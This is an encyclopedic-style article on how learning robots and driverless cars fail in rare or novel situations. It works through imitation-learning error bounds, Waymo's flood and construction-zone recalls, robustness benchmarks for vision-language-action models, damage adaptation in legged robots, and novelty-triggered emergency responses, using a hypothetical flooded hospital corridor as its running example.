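# Self-learning robots in unfamiliar situations, and timely human intervention in emergencies

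## Learning robots and unfamiliar situations

Robot learning is the branch of robotics in which a machine's behaviour comes at least partly from data or from trial and error. A self-learning robot may be an arm that folds laundry, a four-legged or humanoid machine, a surgical robot or a driverless taxi. It acts according to a policy, a rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. The policy is now usually a neural network. Formally, it is a probability distribution π(a | o) over actions a, given an observation o, which may include camera images, an instruction in words and the positions of the robot's joints.

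Learning lets a robot handle objects, rooms and roads that nobody described to it individually. But its competence depends on the experience used to train its policy, and sooner or later it encounters something that experience did not include. If the unfamiliar situation is also an emergency, meaning that irreversible harm will soon follow unless something changes, the robot may get only one attempt. This raises the practical questions of whether a person must be able to intervene while the robot is running, and whether that person could act in time.

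### How robots learn

In imitation learning, an operator steers the robot by remote control through a task such as folding a shirt, while a computer records the camera images and the operator's command at each instant. Engineers then train a network to produce the same commands from the same images. The amount of data needed varies widely. *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of the field by Kadam and Parsa (2026), describes a two-armed system called ACT that learned fine manipulation skills from 50 demonstrations, and a model called RT-1 that needed about 130,000 recorded episodes from 13 robots. In the RT-1 tests, the variety of the data mattered more than its volume. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) starts from two well-known weaknesses of the method. Errors compound, because a small error puts the robot in a situation slightly different from any the demonstrators recorded,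 which makes the next error more likely. The robot can also at best match the people it imitates.

In reinforcement learning, the robot learns from a score instead of a demonstrator. The robot, or a simulated version of it, attempts the task many times. Each complete attempt is a rollout, and each step t earns a reward r_t, although in practice the only informative reward often comes at the end, when the shirt is either folded or not. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected total reward, J(π) = E[r_0 + r_1 + … + r_T], which is the average over all the rollouts the policy might produce. A single score at the end does not show which of several hundred movements helped, so many methods also train a value function, which estimates the reward still to come from a given situation. The advantage of an action is the reward over the next few steps, plus the value of the situation reached,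 minus the value of the situation before. A positive advantage means that things went better than expected, and training makes such actions more frequent. Because the policy is trained to maximise the score rather than to copy people, it can end up better than any human example. However, this requires failed attempts, because the data cannot show that an action is bad until someone or something has taken it.

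A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a kind of network, not a separate way of learning. Engineers take a large model that has already learned to relate pictures to text from web material, and train it further to output robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) counts a model as a VLA only if it requires both images and a verbal instruction as inputs, and excludes models that only choose from a set of ready-made skills. According to Kadam and Parsa, the term dates from a 2023 model called RT-2, and most recent models have 3 to 7 billion parameters. A VLA usually outputs several future actions at once, because a large network can run only a few times a second. Most of the robot training is by imitation, and reinforcement learning may follow. VLAs are attractive for unfamiliar situations because they combine web knowledge with broad robot data. One VLA, π0.5,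 cleaned homes that were not in its training data. The same survey reviews evidence that some VLAs with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene.

### When the learning happens

The phrase "self-learning" suggests a machine that improves as it works. Few commercial robots do.

Much of the learning takes place before deployment. Waymo (2026), Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, reports that its software drives billions of miles in virtual worlds and practises complex scenarios there long before meeting them on public roads. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in the simulator, where the software is rewarded or penalised for its actions and collisions cause no physical harm.

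A second round of learning happens between releases. At Waymo, an automated critic searches the fleet's driving records for poor behaviour. The company generates better alternatives for the same events, trains on them, tests the result in simulation and releases the new version only once its safety process finds no unreasonable risk. Robot arms can improve in the same way. Amin and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence ran a VLA on a task, labelled each rollout as a success or a failure, and had experts correct some mistakes by remote control. They then retrained both the value function and the policy on all the data collected. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the rate of work and roughly halved the failures, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours without a break. These are the company's own measurements, and they come from tasks that a robot can fail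 and repeat, which an emergency does not allow.

Learning during operation means that the robot's policy, or a model the policy relies on, changes while the robot is working. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a delivery drone, which might adjust its model of its own flight to the day's wind and the weight of its parcel.

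Driverless taxis and most commercial robots learn before deployment and between releases, not during operation. A taxi that meets an unfamiliar junction uses the network it had when it left the depot. It may handle the junction well by generalising from earlier training, but the network does not change. One reason, suggested by Waymo's release procedure, is that a policy that changed itself on the road would be untested software.

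### Rare, novel and dangerous situations

Rare, unfamiliar and dangerous situations are different problems for a robot, though ordinary speech blurs the distinction. A safeguard against one may do nothing about another.

A situation is rare if it seldom occurs in the world. Waymo's example of an extremely rare one is a vehicle on fire in the road ahead. A large fleet meets rare situations more often than a single car does because it drives more miles. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that the fleet, which drives millions of miles a week, meets "one in a million events" every week. At one event per million miles, a single car could go for years without meeting any.

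A situation is novel, or out-of-distribution, when it is unlike those in the policy's training data. Formally, researchers compare the probability distribution that produced the training examples with the one that produces what the robot meets in use, and they call a difference between the two a shift. Sinha and colleagues warn that the field has no agreed definition more precise than that. They add that a model can fail even when the two distributions are identical, because a finite training set represents the rarest cases badly. Novel situations can also be common. If engineers train a drone's vision model only on daytime pictures, the drone meets novel conditions every evening.

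How dangerous a mistake is depends on its consequences. If the drone's camera system misses a distant bird of an unknown breed, probably nothing will happen, but if it misses a familiar object nearby, such as a tree, the drone may crash. A device that measured only unfamiliarity would warn about the bird but not the tree.

An accident in Texas shows how the categories overlap. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit slowed but then drove into floodwater too deep to cross. ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) quotes recall papers from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road-safety regulator, which state that on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop in response to detecting a potentially untraversable flooded lane". The situation was rare and dangerous, but on this description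 the software could recognise it. The fault lay in the car's response, so a better detector of unfamiliar scenes might not have helped.

Waymo's repair combined learning between releases with a conventional rule. The company recalled 3,791 vehicles, gave all of them an interim software update and tightened the limits on the weather in which they may drive, as Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reported. More than three weeks after the accident, the full remedy was still in development.

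### The case for learning and the case for a person

One argument for robots that learn is that engineers cannot foresee every situation. An engineer who writes rules for a hospital corridor can list wet floors, stray trolleys and closed doors, and will still leave something out. Waymo says it is impossible to find every edge case on the road. Sinha and colleagues argue that provable safety is virtually unattainable without restrictive assumptions, because nobody can identify every feature of the surroundings that affects a learned component. A trained policy at least produces a response to a situation that nobody listed, and experience with similar cases may make that response sensible. For example, the lanes beside a burning vehicle may be physically clear, so a rule about obstacles would not be triggered. According to Waymo, a model with general knowledge about fire can supply a signal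 to turn round or take another route.

A robot that learns by trial learns from a situation only after acting in it. In *Analogy and metareasoning*, Goel, Fitzgerald and Parashar (2020) describe a conundrum common to all intelligent agents, which must deal with new situations by starting from what they already know. When that knowledge is not enough, an agent may miss its goal, suffer harm or "perhaps even perish". The reinforcement learning objective, J(π), obscures this problem because it is an average over many rollouts. An emergency is a single rollout, and a policy with an excellent average can still do something terrible in it. This is a reason to have a person who can step in. A nurse who has never seen a robot in a flood still knows what a flood is and why the beds must get through.

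Defenders of learning reply that other robots can learn from one robot's failure. One car's mistake in Texas led to new software in thousands of cars. Such an update helps the next town a great deal, but it comes too late for anyone standing beside the first robot. Robots can also practice for a situation such as a flood many times in simulation before they first meet it in the real world, but only if a person or a scenario-generating program has included it.

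Human supervision is not a certain remedy either, because people look away, receive alerts late, and misjudge what they see. Waymo also argues against close supervision itself, saying that a driving system matures only when it has sole responsibility, because human supervisors may unconsciously compensate for weaknesses that novel situations would have exposed. Waymo has an interest in that conclusion because it sells driverless rides, but the mechanism is plausible, and a supervisor who always brakes early also prevents anyone from seeing what the policy would have done.

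The person is still needed in an emergency, when the aim is to prevent harm rather than collect evidence. Whether they can help depends mostly on how many seconds remain, which is easier to judge in a specific case.

### A delivery robot in a flooded corridor

Suppose a wheeled robot carries medicines and linen through a hospital at 2 m/s, a fast walking pace. It learned its policy from demonstrations and simulated practice, all on dry floors and in ordinary traffic. One night a pipe bursts and the staff begin to evacuate a ward. The robot turns a corner into a flooded corridor. Reflections of the ceiling lights break up the camera image, the water hides the floor, the wheels may lose their grip, and people are pushing beds towards the exit the robot is heading for.

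This hypothetical case is rare for the hospital, new to the robot's policy and dangerous for the patients. As in many real emergencies, stopping may not be safe, because a robot that halts in the middle of the corridor blocks the beds. Driverless taxis have already caused a similar problem in traffic. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several Waymo cars could not get through flooded streets during a storm on 18 November 2026 and caused traffic jams. The company responded by suspending its Bay Area service that day.

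Two durations matter in the corridor. The time budget runs from the first detectable sign of danger until nobody can prevent the harm. Takeover time runs from an alert to a person's first effective action. The robot travels another two metres for every second before it slows down.

A robot also has to do something at every moment, even when its own instruments indicate that the policy is out of its depth. Designers therefore surround the policy with other parts; Waymo, for one, runs a separate layer that checks every path its driving model proposes. In the order in which they come into play, the parts are these:

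1. The policy proposes the robot's next movement from its sensor readings.
2. The safety filter checks each proposed movement and changes it if it would take the robot out of a set of safe states.
3. The runtime monitor watches the robot at work and raises an alarm when the situation looks unfamiliar or failure looks likely.
4. The fallback is a simpler behaviour, such as stopping or pulling over to the wall, that takes over when the policy is no longer trustworthy.
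5. The person intervenes, which means stopping, correcting or replacing the robot's behaviour while it is running.
6. Later learning turns the record of the event into training data, so that the next release of the policy has a flooded corridor in its experience.

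## Why learned behaviour can fail on the first encounter

In the flooded corridor, the delivery robot's policy keeps choosing a speed and direction several times a second. Its choices may not be sensible, because they depend on how the network extrapolates from dry floors, which was never measured during training.

Distribution shift, the mismatch between the training data and what the robot meets at work, can cause harm because the network is trained only to make its average error on the training data small. A situation that almost never occurs in those data barely affects the average, so the network can be badly wrong about it and still have a low average error.

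In the corridor, the physics changes as well as the images. The shortest stopping distance is v²/(2μg), where v is the speed, μ the friction coefficient between wheels and floor, and g the acceleration due to gravity. If water lowers μ from 0.5 to 0.1, a robot moving at 2 m/s needs 2 m to stop instead of 0.4 m, and a policy that learned to brake on dry floors brakes too late. The right action also changes, because the robot should now leave the exit clear for the beds. A VLA's web knowledge may help it recognise a flood, but web images do not show how far this particular robot slides.

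### How mistakes compound

A policy can also reach unfamiliar situations when nothing in the world has changed, because its own errors take it there. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage, which Ross and Bagnell had proved in an earlier paper. A task lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. In the situations that arise while the expert is in control, the policy chooses a different action from the expert's with average probability ε. If C(π) is the expected total cost of a run under the policy and C(π*) is the cost under the expert, then

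C(π) ≤ C(π*) + T²ε.

If ε = 0.001 and T = 500 (50 seconds of work at ten decisions a second), the policy makes half a mistake per run on average along the expert's route (500 × 0.001). Yet the bound allows an extra cost of 500² × 0.001 = 250, half of the largest cost a run can have. The extra cost is this high if all the mistakes fall on the first step, where the policy is wrong half the time, and it never finds its way back. Half of the runs then lose all 500 steps, so the average loss is 250. If the mistakes are instead spread evenly over the run, about 61% of runs have no mistakes (0.999⁵⁰⁰), and the average loss is about 107 steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the quadratic growth to the learner's inability to get back on track, and caps the extra cost at T, since a run cannot lose more steps than it has.

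The cost grows more slowly if the expert also supplies the right action for situations that the learner reaches by itself, so that corrections become training data. For a policy whose error is ε in its own situations, Ross and colleagues prove that

C(π) ≤ C(π*) + uTε,

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If u is 1, the extra cost in the example is at most 0.5. If the expert needs ten costly steps to recover, it is at most 5. Doubling the task to 1,000 steps raises the quadratic bound from 250 to 1,000, the entire run, but raises the 0.5 only to 1.

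The improvement depends on u being small, and Ross and colleagues note that in the worst case u grows with T and the improvement disappears. The better bound therefore helps least in emergencies, where some mistakes are irreversible. A robot that drifts towards a wall can straighten up, but if it knocks over a patient, even a perfect expert who takes over immediately cannot undo the injury.

### Must errors compound?

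Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reply that ordinary imitation from recorded demonstrations can do much better than the quadratic bound suggests. They analyse training with the logarithmic loss, which adds up −log π(a | o) over all the expert's recorded actions and so penalises a policy heavily for giving one of them a very low probability. They assume that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and that the set Π of candidate policies contains the expert's own. With n demonstrations, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

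J(π*) − J(π) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ)/n.

Here J is the expected total reward, R is the largest reward available in one run, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. If the reward for each step is at most 1, then R is at most T. The loss then grows in proportion to T as long as the candidate policies use the same parameters at every step, as most networks do.

The proof relies on the fact that the expert and the copy pass through the same situations until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree somewhere in a run is therefore the same whichever of them is in control, so the expert's runs are enough to estimate it, and a run with a disagreement loses at most R. The older bound remains correct for a given ε. Foster and colleagues add that, with this training loss, the chance of any disagreement in a run shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows, however long the run is. In their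 simulations of a walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the copies worse once the reward was scaled to the task's length. They also warn that the theory may not cover some practical problems, such as a set of candidate policies that does not contain the expert's.

Robots raise a further difficulty, because their actions are usually continuous. A copy that should turn a joint by 10 degrees may turn it by 10.01, so it disagrees with the expert almost immediately, and an argument about the first disagreement no longer helps. The outcome depends on whether the small deviation dies away or grows. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that it can grow exponentially with T, even if the expert and the copy are both smooth and deterministic and disturbances die away on their own. In an invented example,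 a deviation of 1 mm that grows by 1% per step reaches about 14 cm after 500 steps.

The proof considers two machines that respond differently to the same commands, each with its own expert. The learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which machine it has. Imitating the expert well enough for one machine can destabilise the other. Doing nothing would keep both stable but would not imitate either expert. In a simulation of such a system, an ordinary cloned policy accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy, which produces actions by gradually refining random noise, did better, and it improved again when it carried out four or eight actions at a time. Zero control input started worse but ended up straying less than any learned policy.

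Executing actions in chunks slows a robot's reaction in an emergency. At ten steps a second, a robot that commits to eight actions does not react to new images for 0.8 seconds, and at 2 m/s it covers 1.6 m in that time. The other remedy is to vary the demonstrations enough to show the expert recovering from many slightly different positions. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) examines both remedies, arguing that changing the learning procedure alone cannot prevent errors from growing exponentially. A humanoid that falls over without constant balancing is an unstable system. For such systems, Simchowitz and colleagues find that in the worst case no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can prevent this exponential growth.

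These theorems describe the worst case, and many real tasks are easier. Foster and colleagues' simulated walker also had continuous actions, but its errors did not grow with the length of the task. Compounding error is thus partly an engineering problem with known remedies. However, all these guarantees assume that the robot works under the same conditions as the demonstrator, including the same friction and range of starting situations. In the flooded corridor, that assumption is false even before the policy makes a mistake.

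### Why more testing does not close the gap

A manufacturer could try to find the dangerous situations by testing for longer, but even a long run without failures only puts an upper limit on the likely failure rate. Suppose each trial fails independently with probability p. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This result is known as the rule of three, and it means that after n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

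A robot that has made 1,000 deliveries without a collision could still have a true collision rate as high as 3 in 1,000. Rarer accidents take far longer to rule out. To show with 95% confidence that a certain kind of crash happens less than once in 100 million miles, a fleet must drive 300 million miles without one. Waymo reports more than 200 million driverless miles. Even if a kind of accident had never happened in those miles, it could still occur about once in 67 million miles. Waymo has also since replaced the software that drove many of those miles.

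The rule also assumes that future trials resemble past ones. If a robot has made a thousand deliveries over dry floors but none over wet floors, the rule gives no bound on its failure rate on wet floors.

A different estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the probability that the next event observed will be of a new kind. It is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If one record is removed from the log at random, its kind will be missing from the rest of the log only if it occurred exactly once, so the share of such records indicates how often new kinds are still turning up.

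Suppose a company's robots have sent 10,000 requests for help. Staff sort them by cause, such as a jammed lift door or a bed across the corridor, and find that 400 causes occur only once. The Good-Turing estimate is 400/10,000, so about 4% of the next requests will have a cause the company has never handled. If the robots send 500 requests a day, that is about 20 a day at first. The share falls with more experience, but perhaps slowly. If the log grew to 20,000 requests and 600 causes occurred only once, the share would still be 3%.

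The estimate depends on how finely staff sort the requests, because finer sorting produces more causes that occur once. It measures novelty rather than danger, and most of the 400 causes might be harmless. It also predicts how often new kinds will appear without describing any of them, and an engineer needs a description to simulate a situation.

### How robot models cope with changed scenes

Researchers can measure part of the problem by changing a familiar task on purpose. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, did this with ten models, most of them VLAs, on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. They changed the layout of the objects, the camera position, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background and the amount of image noise. The success rates of four of the models, in per cent, show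 how much depends on which thing changes:

| Model | Original scene | Camera moved | Arm starts in a different pose | Lighting changed | Background changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 73.0 | 67.7 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 |

Further tests suggested that some models had memorised a routine. Several coped well with extra objects on the table but failed when the target object was in a new place. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the original one. When told to pick up the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, the robot tended to carry out the original task, so success fell almost to zero.

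In tests of paired changes, the model OpenVLA-OFT consistently did worse than the separate effects of each change would predict. For example, if one change leaves 80% of a model's original success and another leaves 50%, the two together should leave 40% if their effects are independent. This matters for emergencies because they seldom change only one thing.

Training on more varied data helped, though unevenly. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes, and its overall success on their benchmark rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a changed starting pose. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) cites higher overall results for newer models, 83.9% for VLANeXt and 85.7% for π0.5, so the lowest figures from 2025 no longer describe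 the best systems.

Even when a robot completes its task, it can do so slowly or clumsily. Higham and colleagues compared only the runs that succeeded. On one group of tasks with a moved camera, π0.5 and VLANeXt succeeded about equally often, in 69.7% and 68.0% of runs. The successful runs of π0.5 typically took 22.5% longer than in the original scene, with 24.1% more jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration) and 37.8% more opening and closing of the gripper. For VLANeXt, all three increases were below 5%. In one run that counted as a success, π0.5 dropped the bowl and picked it up again. Such delays do not lower a benchmark's success rate, but they could use up the time available in an emergency.

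In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) asked whether such simulations predict what real robots do. They tested ACT and π0.5 in simulation on 28 tasks with 19 kinds of change. ACT did better on the unchanged tasks, with average success of 29.2% with one arm and 44.5% with two, against 21.2% and 12.6% for π0.5. But visual changes lowered ACT's success rate by about 29% on average, and π0.5's by only 8 to 10%. Success on the unchanged tasks was therefore a poor guide to robustness. They suspect that pretraining on web data made π0.5 more robust.

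For the hardware check, Morgan and colleagues trained one ACT policy for five real tasks and tested it under seven conditions, including the unchanged one, with 20 trials of each combination. Simulated success rates accounted for about half of the variation in the real ones (R² = 0.49). Agreement was better for relative losses. When each result was expressed as a share of the success rate in the unchanged scene, simulation and reality differed by 12.3 percentage points on average. The simulator can thus help rank weaknesses, but it is a poor guide to a real machine's absolute failure rate. It also models only rigid bodies and omits much of the uncertainty in friction, which is a large part of the problem on a wet floor.

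*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers more of the ways a robot can go wrong, including faulty joint sensors and delayed commands. The researchers tested seven VLAs under 22 kinds of change at three levels of severity, with 13,200 altered runs per model. The models succeeded in 79% to 97% of runs in the original scenes and in 40% to 63% under the changes. Each model kept between 50.2% and 64.6% of its original success rate. Covering part of the camera image reduced success the most, leaving 32.7% on average, while extra objects on the table left 78.0%.

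Success fell much further under some conditions than the averages show. OpenVLA-OFT almost never succeeded when the instruction contained an irrelevant extra clause, even though Fei and colleagues had found that wording had little effect on it. Both results are consistent with a model that makes little use of an instruction's meaning but fails when its format is unfamiliar. At the strongest level of motion blur, the same model kept 2.2% of its original success rate, while a model called TBD-VLA kept about 68%. Delayed commands reduced success for all seven models, which kept only 15.7% to 44.5% of their original rates at the longest delay.

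Some of these tests are harsh, with the strongest settings covering 40% of an image or removing all joint readings. In other respects they are much milder than an emergency. Chen and colleagues apply one change at a time and keep the goal and the definition of success the same. The robot must still put the bowl on the plate, so the benchmark tests whether it can do a familiar job under unfamiliar conditions. In the hospital corridor, the robot would have to abandon its job and find a different one, such as getting out of the way. Dropping a simulated bowl also injures no one, and the robot may have time to pick it up.

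### Safer on average, and still unprepared

A weakness in driverless cars can return after a repair. In May 2026, Waymo cars drove into construction zones on freeways. Waymo issued a recall, updated the software and returned to freeways in July. In November, its cars entered construction zones again. On 11 November, California issued an order about the company's freeway driving, and further recalls followed.

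Construction zones are common, so they were hardly new to the cars. But workers arrange cones, barriers and temporary lane markings differently at each site, and a layout may be unlike any in the training data. A repair can work for the layouts that caused the first incidents and fail on the next one. A car could also recognise a closed lane but respond wrongly, which is how recall papers described the failure on the flooded road in Texas. More pictures of construction zones would help with unfamiliar layouts but might do little to correct a faulty response.

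Months without incidents after a repair can also be misleading. Suppose a fleet passes 100 construction zones a day and has no incursions for 30 days. By the rule of three, those 3,000 passages are still compatible with an incursion rate as high as one in 1,000, or one every ten days. If the layouts change in the meantime, even that bound no longer applies.

Waymo reports that its cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. A system can have a lower overall crash rate and still fail badly in new situations. In a hypothetical example, human drivers have 3 injury crashes per million miles on every kind of road. A driverless car has 0.6 per million miles in familiar conditions, but on one mile in 10,000 it meets something unlike its training, and its rate on those miles is 300 per million. Its overall rate is 0.9999 × 0.6 + 0.0001 × 300, or about 0.63 per million miles. That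 is 79% lower than the human rate, although the car is 100 times as dangerous as a human driver on the unfamiliar miles. If it became twice as dangerous on those miles, its overall rate would rise only to 0.66.

For a city deciding whether to allow the cars, the average is the better guide, because it counts every injury equally and people also crash in unusual conditions. It is much less useful to a road crew foreman, who needs to know what the next car will do at his site. An average collected mainly on city streets would be even less useful to him on a freeway. Unlike human drivers, who make different mistakes, cars with the same software tend to share a weakness, so if one car fails to handle a layout, the next may well fail too.

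## Learning a response before or during the event

A robot can handle an unfamiliar situation on its own if it has practised a similar enough one, or if it can work out a response in time. The main argument for letting it try is speed. If a walking robot's knee locks in mid-stride, the robot may hit the ground before anyone can reach the controls.

### Rehearsal in simulation

Engineers who train a policy in simulation can vary the simulated world between rollouts, so they do not have to foresee the cause of an emergency if the variation covers its effects. Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, trained a four-legged robot with floor friction between 0.05 and 2.0 and motor strength between 50% and 150% of normal. A hospital robot trained over the same range of friction would have practised on floors as slippery as the flooded corridor, where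 friction is assumed to be 0.1, even if its engineers had never considered a burst pipe.

In February 2026 Waymo presented its World Model, which generates whole driving scenes, including events that randomizing friction cannot produce. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large video collection, and produces both camera images and lidar data, the distances a car measures with lasers. Engineers can describe a scene in words, rearrange the traffic, or change what the car did in a recorded drive and simulate what would have followed. Waymo's examples include an elephant, a tornado, a fire and a flooded suburban street with floating furniture.

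Waymo gives no figures for how much this practice improves safety. In April, one of its cars drove into floodwater in Texas. Waymo has not said whether that car's software had been trained on generated floods, so the accident does not show that they are useless. Generating floods is not enough on its own, because the company must also train the car to stop before it enters the water.

By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, an event that the generator produces once in a million runs has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in three million. More runs do not help with an event that the engineers have not thought of and the generator cannot produce. Videos also contain little information about some things that affect a robot, such as the force on a gripper or a particular wheel's grip on soapy water. If the generated water does not behave like real water, the policy may learn a response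 that works only in the simulator.

### Walking again after damage

A robot's body can break in too many ways for engineers to simulate each one. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) gave a six-legged robot a large repertoire of gaits without simulating any damage, hoping that some gaits would still work after the robot was damaged.

They classified gaits by the share of time each of the robot's six legs spends on the ground, with five levels per leg, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possible types. A search program altered gaits at random, tested them on a simulated undamaged robot and kept the fastest of each type. After 40 million attempts, which took about two weeks on one computer, the map held roughly 13,000 gaits, each with a predicted speed.

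When the real robot slows down after an injury, it tests gaits from this map by Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding a good option in few trials. After t trials, the predicted speed of a gait x is

μ_t(x) = P(x) + kᵀK⁻¹(m − p).

P(x) is the simulated speed of gait x, m lists the speeds measured in the trials, and p lists the simulated speeds of the same gaits. The vector k holds the similarity of x to each tested gait, and the matrix K holds the tested gaits' similarity to one another, with an allowance for measurement noise. The robot thus corrects each prediction using the errors it has found in similar gaits.

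For example, suppose the simulation predicts 0.30 m/s for the first gait, but the damaged robot reaches only 0.05 m/s, a shortfall of 0.25. If a similar gait has a simulated speed of 0.28 m/s and a weight of 0.8, its predicted speed falls by 0.20 to 0.08 m/s. The prediction for a very different gait, with a weight of 0.05, falls by only about 0.01 m/s. One bad trial can therefore rule out a whole family of gaits, such as those that rely on a missing leg. The robot next tries a gait with a high predicted speed, one whose speed is very uncertain, or a compromise between the two. It stops searching when a measured speed exceeds 90% of the highest speed predicted for any gait in the map.

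Cully and colleagues tested the robot with one leg shortened, unpowered or missing, and with two legs missing. Across these four kinds of damage, it found a new gait in a median of 8 trials and 66 seconds, without having to diagnose what was broken. With one leg missing, it walked at 0.21 m/s using its new gait, compared with 0.04 m/s using a standard hand-designed gait. The standard gait had reached 0.24 m/s on the intact robot.

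This works well if the robot has a minute to spare and can safely stumble. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) adds that such methods often assume the damaged robot still behaves much like the simulation made before the damage. Trial movements can also make the damage worse, so *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) avoids random test movements and uses motion recorded during the robot's normal gait to work out what is missing.

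Trials are also less informative when nobody resets the robot between them. In *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, Kim (2026) simulated a six-legged robot that began each trial in the position in which the last one ended. A gait that looked good for less than a second could deteriorate later. Kim's method therefore uses earlier, longer simulations to predict how well each gait will last, and subtracts a margin for uncertainty. Over 108 tasks, it chose final gaits that scored 0.106 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those chosen by a simplified version of Cully's approach.

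Kim's method also beat a robot that kept its old gait, but only by 0.086. The simplified version of Cully's approach therefore scored about 0.02 below the old gait. When the score included the trials, even Kim's method had no clear advantage over the old gait. These results come from simulation with a simplified competitor, and Cully's real robot plainly gained from adapting. Still, a robot that experiments during an emergency may do worse for a while than one that keeps its old gait.

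### Adapting within seconds

Newer methods avoid the search. A network practises with many simulated bodies until it can tell from the robot's recent movements how the body has changed. Li and colleagues use two networks for this. One estimates the joint limits and the weight of the trunk from the last 20 control steps, which take 0.4 seconds, and the other uses the estimates to choose the next movement. They tested a real four-legged Unitree Go2, which weighs 15.7 kg, ten times under each of these conditions:

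| Change to the robot | Success without adaptation | Success with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Front-right leg limited to 30% of its range | 20% | 80% |
| Front-right leg limited to 10% of its range | 0% | 30% |
| 2.5 kg load | 30% | 70% |
| 5 kg load | 0% | 50% |

Adaptation clearly helped, but the robot still failed in seven out of ten trials with the nearly locked leg, even though the change was present from the start of each trial. Li and colleagues describe representative runs for changes made while the robot was already walking, but give no success rates. Their simulated training had included both kinds of change, so the robot had to recognise which of many practised conditions it was in.

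In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) tested changes further from the training conditions. They trained one policy on about 100,000 randomly generated robots and gave it a memory of many seconds. When they locked a real robot's knee, it tipped forwards, but within 2 to 3 seconds it was walking on three legs, although no three-legged robot had appeared in training. When they removed its lower legs, it stepped in place for 7 to 8 seconds before it managed to move. They also made a robot balance on two legs without ankle motors. It fell in the first trial but walked steadily in the third, because the policy's memory still included the earlier failures. Liu and colleagues do not report how often these adaptations succeed on real robots.

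Neither system changes its network weights while it works. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026), a survey, distinguishes giving new information to a fixed network from updating the network's parameters. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) makes the same distinction in describing a humanoid that adapts with a frozen policy. This partly avoids the problem of untested software because the robot runs the network its makers tested, although the robot's behaviour now depends on what has just happened to it.

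Walking suits this kind of adaptation because the feedback is fast and clear. If the robot commands a joint to bend and the joint stays still, it can measure the difference within a fraction of a second. The delivery robot in the corridor might detect wheel slip in the same way, but it could not learn from joint readings that it should leave the exit free for patients' beds.

### Inventing a response to an unknown obstacle

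A car approaching an obstacle has no time for a failed first attempt. In *An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations*, Maguire, Ketz and colleagues (2021) tried to have the car find a response during the approach. They first trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a camera image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it, on 72,000 images from an hour of simulated driving in a town without obstacles. The network rebuilds familiar streets better than unfamiliar objects, so the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels can serve as a novelty score, one of several in use.

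The alarm depends on the trend in this error. Twenty times a second, the program fits a curve to the last 15 errors and extends it seven steps, or 0.35 seconds, into the future. If the last three values on the extended curve are above a threshold, the emergency method takes over the brakes, throttle and steering for 30 steps, or 1.5 seconds.

The method has no information about what the obstacle is. After each action, it measures how much the smoothed error has changed since the previous step. It then uses Bayesian optimisation, as Cully's robot did, to predict which combination of speed control and steering will slow the error's growth the most. It experiments for about five steps and then favours whatever has worked best, giving older measurements less weight because the scene keeps changing. Maguire and colleagues reason that when the view becomes more familiar, the car is usually leaving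 the danger behind. Where no action can reduce the error, braking still slows its growth.

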